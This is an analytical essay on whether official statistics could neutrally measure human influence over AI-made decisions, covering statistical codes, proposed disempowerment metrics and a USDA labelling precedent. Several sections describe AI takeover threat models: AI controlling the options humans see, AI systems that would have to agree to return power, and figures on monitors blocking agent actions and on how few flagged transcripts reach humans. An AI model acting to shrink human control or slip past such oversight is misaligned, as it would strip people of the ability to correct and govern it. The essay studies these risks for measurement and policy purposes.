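# Statistical neutrality and the measurement of human influence over decisions made with AI

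## What relevance and impartiality require of a statistical agency

Official statistics are figures that a national statistical office, or another body with a legal duty, produces under published professional standards. Examples include the unemployment rate, the consumer price index and the census count. Canada concentrates the work in one office, Statistics Canada, while the United States spreads it over sixteen recognised agencies and units. In Britain, ministries produce official statistics alongside the Office for National Statistics. The United Nations, in *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2023), distinguishes these figures, which exist to inform society at large, from data that an authority gathers for administration, surveillance, commerce or regulation. An office may take on a new indicator under a mandate, meaning a law, regulation or intergovernmental decision that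 requires the measurement, or it may add one to its work programme because users ask for it, after weighing the request against others. The office then settles a definition, tests survey questions or other data sources, often publishes early results as provisional, and begins regular production if the results hold up.

Some AI researchers want a regular indicator of how much influence people keep over the decisions that affect them as organisations hand those decisions to AI. They worry about gradual disempowerment, the thesis that AI could cause people to lose that influence through many small steps. "Disempowerment" is a normative concept because its definition includes a judgement that something bad has happened. A statistician who gets the request may therefore take it as an invitation to produce figures to promote a cause, and decline. The profession's rules may not support that refusal,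 because they regulate how an office works much more strictly than what it works on.

### The Fundamental Principles

The most widely shared rules are the ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics. The Conference of European Statisticians drafted them in 1991, when statistical offices in Central Europe and the former Soviet Union were going through what the UN's *Implementation of the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2003) calls an "existential crisis". Those offices had to win back public trust, and their governments had to learn what a statistical office was for. Ministers in the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted the Principles in 1992. The UN Statistical Commission followed in 1994, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them on 29 January 2014. The Assembly added in its resolution that such principles need legal guarantees and respect "at all political levels".

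Principle 1 in *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (United Nations) covers relevance, impartiality and equal access. It opens by calling official statistics "an indispensable element in the information system of a democratic society". Their intended users are public authorities, businesses and citizens, and their subjects are economic, demographic, social and environmental conditions. The guidelines that the United Nations (2015) issued for putting the Principles into practice add peace and security, and welfare, as newer subjects. Data on who or what decides on a person's loan or working hours would fit fairly easily under "social".

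Only statistics that meet "the test of practical utility" belong in a statistical office's programme, so an office should not publish a figure merely because someone can calculate it. The United Nations explained in 2003 that a figure meets the test if it is relevant, of suitable quality and in a form that people can use easily and correctly, and that offices achieve this by understanding what users need. The 2015 guidelines define relevance as the degree to which statistics meet the needs of "current and potential" users. The word "potential" leaves room for an indicator that nobody yet relies on. But offices should also document the types of decision that their statistics inform, so anyone proposing an indicator should be able to name a decision that it would change.

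The phrase "on an impartial basis" follows the verbs "compiled and made available", so it governs how an office compiles and releases a figure, not the choice of subject. The United Nations guidelines confirm this reading. They describe impartiality as developing, compiling and disseminating statistics in a "neutral and unbiased manner", choosing data and methods on statistical considerations, and treating all users equally.

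The closing clause bases all this on "citizens' entitlement to public information". The public has a claim on the result of a survey, and a government does not own that result just because it paid for the survey. This is why the guidelines insist that everyone get a new figure at the same time.

Principle 2 requires agencies to choose methods and procedures according to "strictly professional considerations", so a minister may ask for a poverty figure but may not choose the formula. Principle 3 requires agencies to publish their sources, methods and procedures. This may be the most useful protection for a contested concept, because a reader who dislikes an indicator's name can still look up exactly what the office counted. Principle 4 entitles agencies to comment on misuse and erroneous interpretation of statistics. An office that counted automated decisions could therefore publicly correct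 a campaigner who presented every such decision as a human defeat or a vendor who called them all progress. But the United Nations guidelines warn that an office that joins a public argument about its own figures may come to look "defensive or no longer impartial".

### What an office has to do

On user needs, the 2015 guidelines mostly tell a statistical office to identify its users, meet them regularly, survey their satisfaction, and consult them before changing a statistic. The office should also plan its work so that it can judge between competing needs, and set its priorities openly. Many countries do this through a council; Lithuania's brings together users, respondents and producers. Slovenia has a Methodological Council with outside academics, which gives an opinion on every new survey, so people with no stake in a new indicator's adoption review it. The guidelines also say that offices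 should inform users about gaps between the concept they measured and the concept the user cares about, which bears directly on contested concepts. An agency can therefore follow the guidelines while measuring something narrower than the public's question, as long as it is open about the difference.

The instructions on impartiality are more concrete. Offices should decide on sources, methods and dissemination on statistical grounds alone. They should announce release dates in advance, give notice of changes in method, correct errors promptly and keep releases clearly separate from political statements. If any official sees a figure early, the office should limit that access and disclose it publicly. *UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*, from the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), lists similar criteria, including a stricter one that releases and press statements should contain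 no policy-prescriptive statements.

When the Statistical Commission discussed in 2015 how to tell whether an office complies with the Principles, there was no agreed definition of compliance. A working group offered a partial answer in the UN Statistical Commission's *Supplementary chapter to the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics Implementation Guidelines* (2020), which sets out a maturity model. An office rates itself as Developing, Practicing or Leading on each Principle, with relevance, impartiality and equal access under one heading. It then takes up the activities that belong to the next level, with help from material such as Eurostat's user satisfaction surveys. The working group preferred steady improvement and did not want offices to "tick the box" for the top grade. It also considered peer review, which it thought useful where countries volunteer, and outside certification,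 which it put off because of the time and cost. The model is reasonable management advice, but an office's rating of itself is weak evidence that it is impartial.

### The European, British and American rules

The European Statistics Code of Practice dates from 2005 and was revised in 2011 and 2017. It has sixteen principles, according to the Croatian Bureau of Statistics' *Code of practice of European Statistics*. Eurostat's page for the Code's twentieth anniversary, *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025), still pointed readers to the 2017 edition. *European Statistics Code of Practice principles*, published by Bulgaria's National Statistical Institute, lists impartiality and objectivity under "institutional environment", with professional independence, and relevance under "statistical output", with accuracy and timeliness. Impartiality is thus required of the agency and relevance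 of the statistics it produces. Regulation 223/2009, the EU law behind the Code, requires authorities to develop, produce and disseminate statistics in a "neutral" manner, but it does not list neutral subjects. Many of the subjects come from EU legislation, so elected politicians choose much of what Europe's statisticians measure.

Britain's text is the newest of the three. The Office for Statistics Regulation, a watchdog that produces no statistics itself, released edition 3.0 of its *Code of Practice for Statistics* on 30 October 2025. The code groups ten principles under trustworthiness, quality and value, and states each as a "do" and a "don't". Staff should be impartial and professional, and should not withhold figures under political or commercial influence or restrict a release because the statistics "make for uncomfortable reading". On relevance, they should listen to users, respond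 promptly and explain which requests they can reasonably take up. Value to users is "the ultimate goal", and statistics serve the public good by "informing understanding and shaping action". A British statistician therefore does not break the code by hoping that a figure will lead somebody to act. The code also has a temporary label for unfinished work, "official statistics in development", which producers may use while testing a figure with users, but only if they are confident that it already gives some insight.

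Statisticians at the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero combine relevance with impartiality, at least on paper. They work closely with policy colleagues to learn what those colleagues need, and keep the production process "entirely independent from political influence".

The American rules start from Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, which the Office of Management and Budget, part of the President's executive office, issued in 2014. The directive gives federal statistical agencies four responsibilities: to produce relevant and timely information, do credible and accurate work, be objective, and protect the confidentiality of the people who answer. It also lets agencies decide what information to collect and which methods to use. A 2018 Act wrote the four responsibilities into statute, defining "relevant" as likely to be useful to policymakers and to public and private users of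 data, and "objective" as accurate, clear, complete and unbiased. In October 2024 the Office of Management and Budget added a regulation that requires departments with recognised statistical agencies to support them and let them do this work without interference.

The three sets of rules are close in substance to the UN's. They differ more in how they are enforced. Britain has a regulator that can remove the "accredited official statistics" label from a series. The EU has legislation and peer reviews, the United States has a statute and a regulation that bind departments, and the UN can, in effect, only persuade.

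### Four things "neutral" can mean

People who want an indicator to be neutral can mean at least four things, and the texts treat them very differently.

A *neutral topic* would be one whose selection favours nobody. None of the codes requires this, and no statistical office could achieve it. The agenda for 2027 in the UN Statistical Commission's *Report on the fifty-seventh session* (2026) includes poverty, drug use, and food security and nutrition. The 2026 session dealt with slums, refugees and disasters. The Commission's *Report on the fifty-sixth session* (2025) includes a decision on crime and criminal justice. Statisticians treat these harms and risks as ordinary subjects. No provision in the UN, European, British or American texts bars an agency from measuring a harm or a risk. The texts regulate who chooses the subject and how openly. The United Nations guidelines give the chief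 statistician authority over the scope and content of data, after consultation with users. An office could therefore measure every harm of a technology and none of its benefits, with impeccable methods each time, and the only safeguard would be the visibility of its priorities.

A definition is *neutral* if people who disagree about the value of the thing defined can all apply it and get the same result. For example, a person counts as unemployed if he or she has no job, is available for one and is looking. An economist who thinks some unemployment is healthy and a trade unionist who thinks it is a scandal will count the same people. "Disempowerment", as it stands, is not neutral in this sense. If a hospital lets software set the order of its waiting list, somebody has to decide whether the doctors lost influence they ought to have kept, or shed a chore, before the change can be counted as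 disempowerment. The codes regulate the procedure for choosing definitions, which covers professional considerations, consultation with scientists and, under Principle 9, international concepts and classifications where these exist. None of them requires a definition to be free of value judgements, and philosophers dispute whether any definition of a social condition could be.

*Neutral question wording* concerns the questionnaire. A survey could ask workers whether their employer has taken decisions away from them and given them to a computer, or it could ask who or what sets their shifts. Both questions are about influence, but only the first is leading. The general texts give little guidance on wording. The 2015 guidelines list "loaded questions" as a type of misuse, along with biased samples and the discarding of unfavourable data, and otherwise leave the matter to professional standards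 for survey design. Statisticians have many such standards, so the lack of detail probably does little harm.

*A neutral release* reaches everybody at once, on a date fixed beforehand, in language that takes no side. This gets by far the most attention in the codes, which even include rules for press conferences and for correcting mistakes. The United Nations guidelines call for separating the "policy-neutral release" of data by agencies from its interpretation by policy officials. An office that published a falling index of human influence could report the fall but could not recommend a law to stop it.

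A statistician who rejects a proposal by arguing that an impartial agency does not measure bad things contradicts the rules on relevance and impartiality. The objection that a definition assumes its own conclusion is far stronger, because two competent offices could apply such a definition to the same facts and disagree.

### When the most wanted figure is the most disputed

To be relevant, a statistical office has to produce the figures people want most, and people tend to want figures most when they are arguing. Users care about prices, poverty and output because wages, benefits and elections depend on them. For the same reason, somebody in power usually cares about the results.

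A 2003 United Nations survey gives some idea of the overlap. Of the 194 national offices surveyed, 112 replied. Ninety-eight per cent reported that they chose their methods free from political interference, and 95 per cent reported no interference in their work plans. But 20 per cent needed political approval to publish in specific cases. The examples were census results, the consumer price index, poverty numbers and gross domestic product, plus, in one country, "sensitive issues" that might harm the economy. These are more or less the most used figures a statistical office produces. In another country the minister received the consumer price index a day early, to allow time for possible press interviews. The data are old and self-reported, and the offices had reasons to present themselves well. UN staff also noted that respondents seemed to have understood the question about work plans in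 different ways. Still, offices reported political checks on publication much more often than interference in their methods, which suggests that governments cared more about the results than about the concepts behind them.

Relevance and impartiality can conflict when a statistical office chooses what to measure, before it has any results. Organised groups write letters and sit on user councils, so the office hears more from them than from people without an organisation. If it starts to count something because campaigners asked, their opponents will complain that it took a side. If it refuses *because* campaigners asked, it gives the opponents a veto, which is also taking a side. The office cannot avoid the problem by doing nothing, because leaving a subject uncounted also helps somebody.

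The guidelines handle the conflict by dividing the work into stages. An office consults users and scientists while it develops a statistic, but compilation and release should then be free from interference. The guidelines list "potential advocacy" among the benefits of early consultation, apparently meaning that people who helped to shape a statistic will later speak up for it. The division works well for something like a price index, where nearly everyone agrees on the aim and the danger is that a minister will try to influence the result. It helps less with a contested concept, because defining the concept requires a value judgement, and the office settles the definition during development, when the guidelines allow interested parties to take part.

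The two duties also carry different penalties. An agency that loses relevance "will be marginalised", according to the United Nations guidelines, but this decline is slow and a later director can reverse it. The guidelines are harsher on professional standards and ethics, warning that even minor offences or unsubstantiated accusations can damage an institution's reputation for a long time and that repair is extremely difficult. A head of office who takes both warnings seriously will lean towards caution. Fear of lasting damage to the agency's reputation probably keeps more contested concepts out of work programmes than any rule about subject matter does. To overcome it, a proposer needs either a definition that opponents can accept or a mandate that makes a legislature responsible for the choice.

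### Pressure on agencies since 2025

Events in the United States have given heads of statistical offices more reason for caution. Early in 2025 the Commerce Department disbanded two committees of outside experts that advised the government on economic statistics, a kind of body the UN guidelines recommend. On 1 August President Donald Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published a weak jobs report. The report put job growth in July at 73,000 and cut the earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Trump alleged, without evidence, that the figures were rigged. Revisions are routine because some employers respond late, although this one was unusually large. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. In September the Department of Agriculture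 announced that it would end its annual report on household food security.

Under CARICOM's criteria, the law should specify the reasons for which a chief statistician's term can end, and these may not include reasons that compromise professional or scientific independence. American law gives the labour statistics commissioner a four-year term "unless sooner removed" and names no grounds for removal. The 2024 regulation did not protect Commissioner McEntarfer either, because its duties fall on departments and it was the President who dismissed her.

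The dismissal also shows the limits of neutral language. The number of jobs on employers' payrolls is among the driest concepts in official statistics. Trump objected to the result, not to the topic, the definition or the wording of a question. A cautious work-programme committee may accept an indicator of human influence if it has a descriptive name, but the name will not protect the indicator, or the official who signs it off, once the figures embarrass a government.

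The international response has been deliberately mild. In 2023 the UN Statistical Commission endorsed the idea of an independent advisory board that would address non-compliance with the Principles, the United Nations reported that December. By March 2025, five months before the dismissal in Washington, member states had softened the proposal. The Commission renamed the body the Consultative Advisory Board, stressed that its role was "advisory and non-prescriptive", and replaced the phrase "addressing instances of non-adherence" with "providing guidance to strengthen adherence". The board can advise a government that breaks the Principles but cannot force it to comply, and it is to keep matters confidential and respect each country's governance framework. The Commission endorsed the board's members in March 2026.

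## The indicators of human influence that AI researchers propose

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever rebelled. On their account, economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought and so have to keep people reasonably satisfied. That dependence weakens if AI does the work more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Handing tasks to AI may be sensible for each firm or ministry, and those that refuse lose ground to those that don't. Losses in one system spread to the others because economic power brings political and cultural influence. Eventually people would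 be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction.

In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people make a shrinking share of the decisions while output and household incomes rise, so the usual economic statistics might look excellent. The paper therefore calls for new indicators, but it acknowledges that many of the systems to be measured have no external reference point. Nobody has observed an economy that could do without people, so nobody knows what a dangerously low score would look like.

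### Metrics for the economy, culture and politics

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of gross domestic product, which has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for over a century. They would add an AI share, separate from labour and capital. National accountants currently treat the return on software as income from capital, so a statistical office would have to separate the AI portion from the rest. They also propose tracking the scale of "unsupervised AI spending", the distribution of wealth between "AI-heavy and human-centric industries", and the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems.

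That last fraction comes closest to what most people would mean by human influence over decisions, but it is hard to compute. An office would need a list of all the major decisions companies made in a year, a rule for what counts as major, and a rule for what counts as "primarily". Suppose a retailer's software recommends closing forty shops and the board approves the list in ten minutes. A lawyer would say the board made the decision, while a researcher worried about disempowerment might say the software did.

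Kulveit and colleagues propose cultural metrics that include the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are, and changes in how culture passes from person to person. They also want tests of whether AI can sway people emotionally, write persuasive prose or invent new ideologies. Their political metrics include the complexity of legislation, the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security services, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They would also look for interactions between these areas and the economy, such as AI taking part in lobbying, which turns economic power into political power.

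The paper presents these proposals as a research agenda. It leaves open how to distinguish AI that augments people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and most of the metrics depend on that distinction. Until there is a way to tell the two apart, a rise in most of these metrics could be either good or bad.

### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) found "no widely accepted metrics" for the loss of human decision-making. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, borrows from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring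 the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who or what belongs to them.

Suppose that a bank's credit committee has five human members and decides by majority. Any three members can decide a loan application, which gives ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. If the bank gives one seat to an AI system, only four of the ten coalitions are entirely human. With two AI seats, only one coalition is entirely human. With three, none is, and the AI systems can outvote the two people whenever all three agree. The minimal coalition size is three in every case, so only the composition metric changes. If the bank had instead cut the committee to three people, the minimal size would have dropped from three to two.

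These changes correspond to two of the three routes by which Moon and Boudreaux think AI reduces human agency, "AI enfranchisement" and "human disenfranchisement". The third is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see. If software screens 400 loan applications and forwards twenty to a committee, the committee can be entirely human and never learn about the other 380. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle and "practically invisible". An office that surveyed the committee would find full human control. To detect the problem, the office would need the software's records of the applications it left out.

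The model also has a formal end state, a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A firm whose only owner decides everything is already in that state without any AI, so the mathematics alone does not make it alarming. The alarm comes from three further claims Boudreaux makes about why people could not get out: the AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many organisations would be expensive. These claims are plausible but empirical, and the coalition metrics do not test them. Moon and Boudreaux partly address this by recommending that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making.

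The model suits bodies with votes and written rules. Most decisions in organisations involve neither, so a statistician would have to work out who could have blocked each one. Boudreaux's simpler suggestions may be more useful for a survey. He would ask how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend in each than about its level, which partly avoids the problem of the missing reference point.

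### A company that measures itself

AI companies have gone furthest in delegating work to AI, and some of the most specific proposals concern them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. People disagree about how much it needs, because oversight takes money and time, and data cannot settle that value judgement. The paper therefore sensibly tracks changes in the need rather than its absolute level. The metrics it considers most feasible for companies include the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do.

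In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic began to publish figures of this sort about itself. Its AI model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development and leads or collaborates on over 90 per cent, according to Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The 26 per cent is for August. Reuters gave 1 per cent for March, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave less than 1 per cent for February.

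Anthropic took the grades from the autonomy levels of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. They run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI needs no human. At AL4, AI does most of a task from high-level prompts and people only supervise. To apply the levels, according to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. It then had Claude study how staff did each kind of task, and had a separate Claude model assign the grades.

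So the 26 per cent comes from the company's own product rating how much it does. The figure may still be right. A human coder would also have to judge what "leads" means, and the rise since February is too large for lenient grading alone to explain, unless the grader or the method changed in between. But a statistical office would want people to grade a sample of the same tasks and would publish how often their grades matched the model's.

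Other figures in the release need less judgement. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that AI agents made in August. A second system, which checks completed work, flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 of those went to a human reviewer. That ratio may be more informative about human influence than the headline number, because it measures how much of the flagged activity a person sees.

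Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the exercise as a way to give the public "visibility" and says outside evaluators will verify such metrics. In an early example of outside access, the company kept considerable control over the published evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, covers a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Statistical offices also keep companies' data confidential, but they don't let the companies they survey edit their reports.

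### How neutral the metrics are

Most of the problems with these metrics come from their definitions. Measuring a danger does not disqualify any of them, because no statistical code requires a neutral topic.

Some of the proposed terms presuppose harm. "Disempowerment" does so openly, while "unsupervised" implies that somebody should have been watching. Yet if a manager gives purchasing software a monthly budget and lets it buy paper and toner, the spending is unsupervised in the same sense as a standing order at a bank. "Disenfranchisement" means taking away someone's vote, usually unjustly, and Chan and colleagues' "AI subversion incidents" also implies a negative judgment. Anthropic's terms are more favorable. An AI that "leads" or "collaborates" sounds like a talented colleague, but a trade union might prefer to say that the company has removed people from a quarter of the work. Some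 people would object to an official indicator that used either vocabulary.

Override rates, minutes available per decision, headcounts of researchers, the number of blocked actions and labour's share of income are all proposed indicators based on simple counts, so people who disagree about AI would get the same numbers. The numbers can still be hard to interpret. If loan officers override the software half as often as they did last year, the software may have improved or the officers may have stopped reading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows this ambiguity in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding tool. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more expertise people had in the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A simple measure of delegation would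 therefore score the experts as having given up more than the novices, although the experts probably understood best what they were delegating.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They reserve the term "permanent human disempowerment" for cases where people have lost influence and every realistic way of regaining it. An annual survey can measure who makes decisions that year, but not whether people could later regain the influence they have lost.

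Other metrics rest on a contested theory. The clearest case is the complexity of legislation, which Kulveit and colleagues suggest as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. An office could easily count the words, clauses and cross-references in each year's statutes, but it is doubtful that these counts would show how well people understand them. Drafters often lengthen a law to make it clearer, and tax codes were too complex for most readers long before AI could draft legislation. If citizens use AI to explain statutes, they could also come to understand the law better in the same year that it becomes more complex. Measuring the effectiveness of democratic mechanisms has a similar problem, because an office would need to know what a government would have done had people voted differently, which political scientists dispute for every election.

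*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates the decline of "human institutional capacity" to a threshold beyond which recovery is infeasible. The simulation reaches that threshold in 15 to 20 years without safeguards and in 25 to 35 years with some of them. The paper offers no way to observe this capacity in an actual institution, so these estimates follow from its assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki are more careful with their "capability-control gap", which subtracts society's capacity to control AI from what AI can do. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale and call the gap "conceptual shorthand".

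Chan and colleagues suggest surveys on the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. When an office has to collect data by survey, the wording of the questions matters. A doctor or loan officer who is asked how often he overrules the computer will suspect that "never" is the wrong answer. System logs would avoid this problem where employers keep them.

Company figures differ most from official statistics in how they are released. Anthropic intends to publish regularly, but it chooses the date, the metrics and the framing. In its September post, it tied the numbers to a policy debate, saying that the public needs more information as the world considers slowing AI development, which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for. A statistical office could not include that statement in a release. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report some figures to governments in confidence,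 perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. Official business surveys already work this way, but statistical offices usually suppress a total when so few firms contribute that a competitor could work out one firm's answer. Totals for the most advanced models might be suppressed for this reason, since only a handful of companies build them. The approach should work better for banks or hospitals because there are many more of them.

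### Who wants the figures

Among the researchers proposing indicators, Chan and colleagues explain most clearly which decisions their metrics would inform. Companies may need to know whether human review is keeping pace with what AI produces, and policymakers may have to decide what companies must report or whether to require a minimum of human involvement. Moon and Boudreaux have a similar use in mind, which is to set minimum levels of human participation in elections and government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In all these cases, though, the researchers are describing what they think other people should want.

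Britain provides the best evidence that a government wants something like these indicators. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement. One is that AI does what people want "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Another is that governments and the public hear about the risks and developers report incidents quickly. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and plans to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

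Without measuring something, it is hard to tell whether people can still step in, so the first guardrail at least implies a demand for data. But Burnham was talking about the most advanced AI models. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) transcribes the exchange, which began with a question about companies using AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham answered by reading from a letter in which the AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go. He asked the companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not ask the Office for National Statistics to find out how many councils, insurers or employers let software decide things. Someone proposing that survey could cite his speech as a sign of interest, but not as a request. If the survey went ahead,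 opposition parties and journalists could use it to judge his promise.

### Has any agency refused?

None of these works reports that a statistical agency was offered an indicator of human influence and rejected it as advocacy. That agencies would do so is a hypothesis, and there are at least three other possible explanations for the lack of official indicators: nobody has asked agencies for one, the questions would place too great a burden on respondents, or there is no agreed definition to measure.

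The rival explanations have more direct support so far. Moon and Boudreaux address their recommendations to researchers, policymakers, organisations and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American standards body, and Chan and colleagues address theirs to companies, governments and third parties such as research nonprofits. Neither list includes a statistical office. As for cost, Anthropic had to sort 15,000 tasks with the help of its own AI to produce one percentage, and few employers could do the same for a government form. Several of the researchers who propose indicators concede that a definition is lacking.

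If the word "disempowerment" is what puts agencies off, a descriptive name should make the indicator noticeably easier to adopt. A new name would do little if the obstacle is the cost or the missing definition. If nobody has asked agencies for the indicator, the first step is to write to a statistical office.

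## The United States: from "hunger" to "very low food security"

From the mid-1990s until 2006, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reported how many households were "food insecure with hunger". This is evidence against the idea that statistical agencies refuse loaded words such as "hunger" on principle. In 2006 the USDA renamed the category "very low food security" without changing the method, and in 2025 it ended the series. Because only the name changed in 2006, the case gives some idea of how much a neutral label can help an indicator.

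### How the survey worked

The measure goes back to the National Nutrition Monitoring and Related Research Act of 1990, which called for a standard way to define food insecurity and collect data on it. The Act had 47 cosponsors from both parties, and President George H. W. Bush signed it, according to *The Last U.S. Hunger Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Government and private experts agreed on a measure in 1994. The Census Bureau first asked the questions in 1995, as a supplement to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate. USDA's Economic Research Service sponsored the supplement and analysed the answers.

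*Household Food Security in the United States in 2024* (Rabbitt, Reed-Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists the 18 questions. Ten are for all households, and eight more are for households with children. They range from worrying that food will run out to going a whole day without eating. Each specifies a lack of money as the reason, which excludes people who are dieting or fasting. One adult answers for the household. "Sometimes" and "often" count as yes, and three follow-up questions count as yes if the hardship occurred in three or more months of the year. Households with incomes above 185 per cent of the poverty line skip the questions and count as food secure if their answers to two screening questions show no sign of food problems.

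The agency then counts the affirmative answers. A count is enough because USDA uses the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. The model assumes that a household's hardship has a single severity, *s*, and that each question has its own severity, *b*. The probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *s*)), so a household has an even chance of saying yes when *s* equals *b*. If the model holds, the total number of yes answers contains all the survey's information about *s*. Two households that answer the same set of questions and have the same total get the same score, even if they said yes to different questions.

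| Yes answers, no children (of 10) | Yes answers, with children (of 18) | Label before 2006 | Label from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Food secure | High food security |
| 1–2 | 1–2 | Food secure | Marginal food security |
| 3–5 | 3–7 | Food insecure without hunger | Low food security |
| 6–10 | 8–18 | Food insecure with hunger | Very low food security |

Suppose a mother of two answers for her family. During the year she sometimes worried that food would run out, the food sometimes didn't last, and the family sometimes couldn't afford balanced meals. That makes three affirmative answers, so the household is food insecure. She and her husband also skipped meals (four), did so in some months but not every month (five), and she ate less than she felt she should (six). They sometimes relied on a few cheap foods for the children (seven) and sometimes couldn't give them a balanced meal (eight).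 Eight affirmative answers put the family in the most severe category. If the parents had skipped meals in only two months, the total would have been seven and the family would have been in the next less severe category. A couple without children would have reached the most severe category with the first six answers.

The interviewer also asked the mother whether she was ever hungry but didn't eat because there wasn't enough money for food. She said no, and she reported no hungry children. Before 2006, USDA would still have classified her household as "food insecure with hunger".

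### The objection to the word

Staff at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, were among those who doubted the label. Richard Bavier of the budget office wrote an unpublished critique of the "hunger prevalence estimates" in August 2003, and in March 2004 he presented a critique to a panel of ten experts. Both are in a reference list published by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. USDA had asked the National Academies to convene the panel and review the measure after ten years of use.

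Critics mainly objected that a household could carry the "hunger" label although nobody in it had reported being hungry. In the 2006 survey, 69 per cent of respondents in the most severe category said they had gone hungry because they couldn't afford food, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Security in the United States*, so nearly a third had not said so. The proportion was the same in 2024. The critics were right on this point, even if a budget office may well prefer a term that creates less pressure to spend.

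The panel's interim report, *Measuring Food Insecurity and Hunger* (National Research Council, 2005), found no clear conceptual basis for some of the concepts in the survey. The final report, *Food Insecurity and Hunger in the United States* (National Research Council, 2006), sorted existing definitions of hunger into four groups: a craving for food; the uneasy feeling of not having eaten for a while; the discomfort, illness, weakness or pain caused by a prolonged, involuntary lack of food; and the lack of food itself. Everybody regularly experiences the first two, and the fourth is the same as food insecurity, so the panel chose the third as its definition of hunger.

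Hunger in this sense is a condition of individuals. In a badly off household, the parents may be hungry while the children eat, or everyone may get by on rice but worry about food. Interviewing one adult about the household therefore can't establish how many people in it are hungry, and the scale gave the hunger questions no special weight. A survey of companies about their use of AI would have a similar problem if it were titled as a count of disempowered people.

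The panel found USDA's reports more careful than other documents, but even they contained a heading about how often "people were hungry", which the survey couldn't measure. It concluded that any label containing "hunger" would mislead many readers. It recommended that USDA consider other labels and state in every annual report that the figures were not estimates of hunger among individuals. It also wanted USDA to continue the household survey and develop a separate measure of hunger for individuals.

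The panel called hunger "politically sensitive and evocative" and placed the labels "at the heart of the criticism" of the whole system. But its reasoning didn't depend on how emotive the word was. As a precedent, it cited another committee's advice to avoid "proficiency", a word that upsets few people, in reporting an adult literacy test that was not designed to measure proficiency.

USDA agreed and introduced the new labels later in 2006. It kept the questions, scoring and thresholds the same, and told users that they could compare the new figures directly with the old. Under the new labels, the 3.9 per cent of households classified as "food insecure with hunger" in 2004 would have been classified as having "very low food security".

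### "A technical, bloodless word"

Anti-hunger groups considered the new term a euphemism. Baptist Standard's *Low food security masks hunger in US* quotes David Beckmann, then president of the Christian anti-hunger group Bread for the World, who called it a "technical, bloodless word". He said the word "hunger" moves people to act. Critics also complained that the government had delayed the 2006 report, usually published in October, until after the November elections. If the delay was political, it was a worse breach of impartiality than either label, because the statistical codes require release dates that nobody can move to suit a government.

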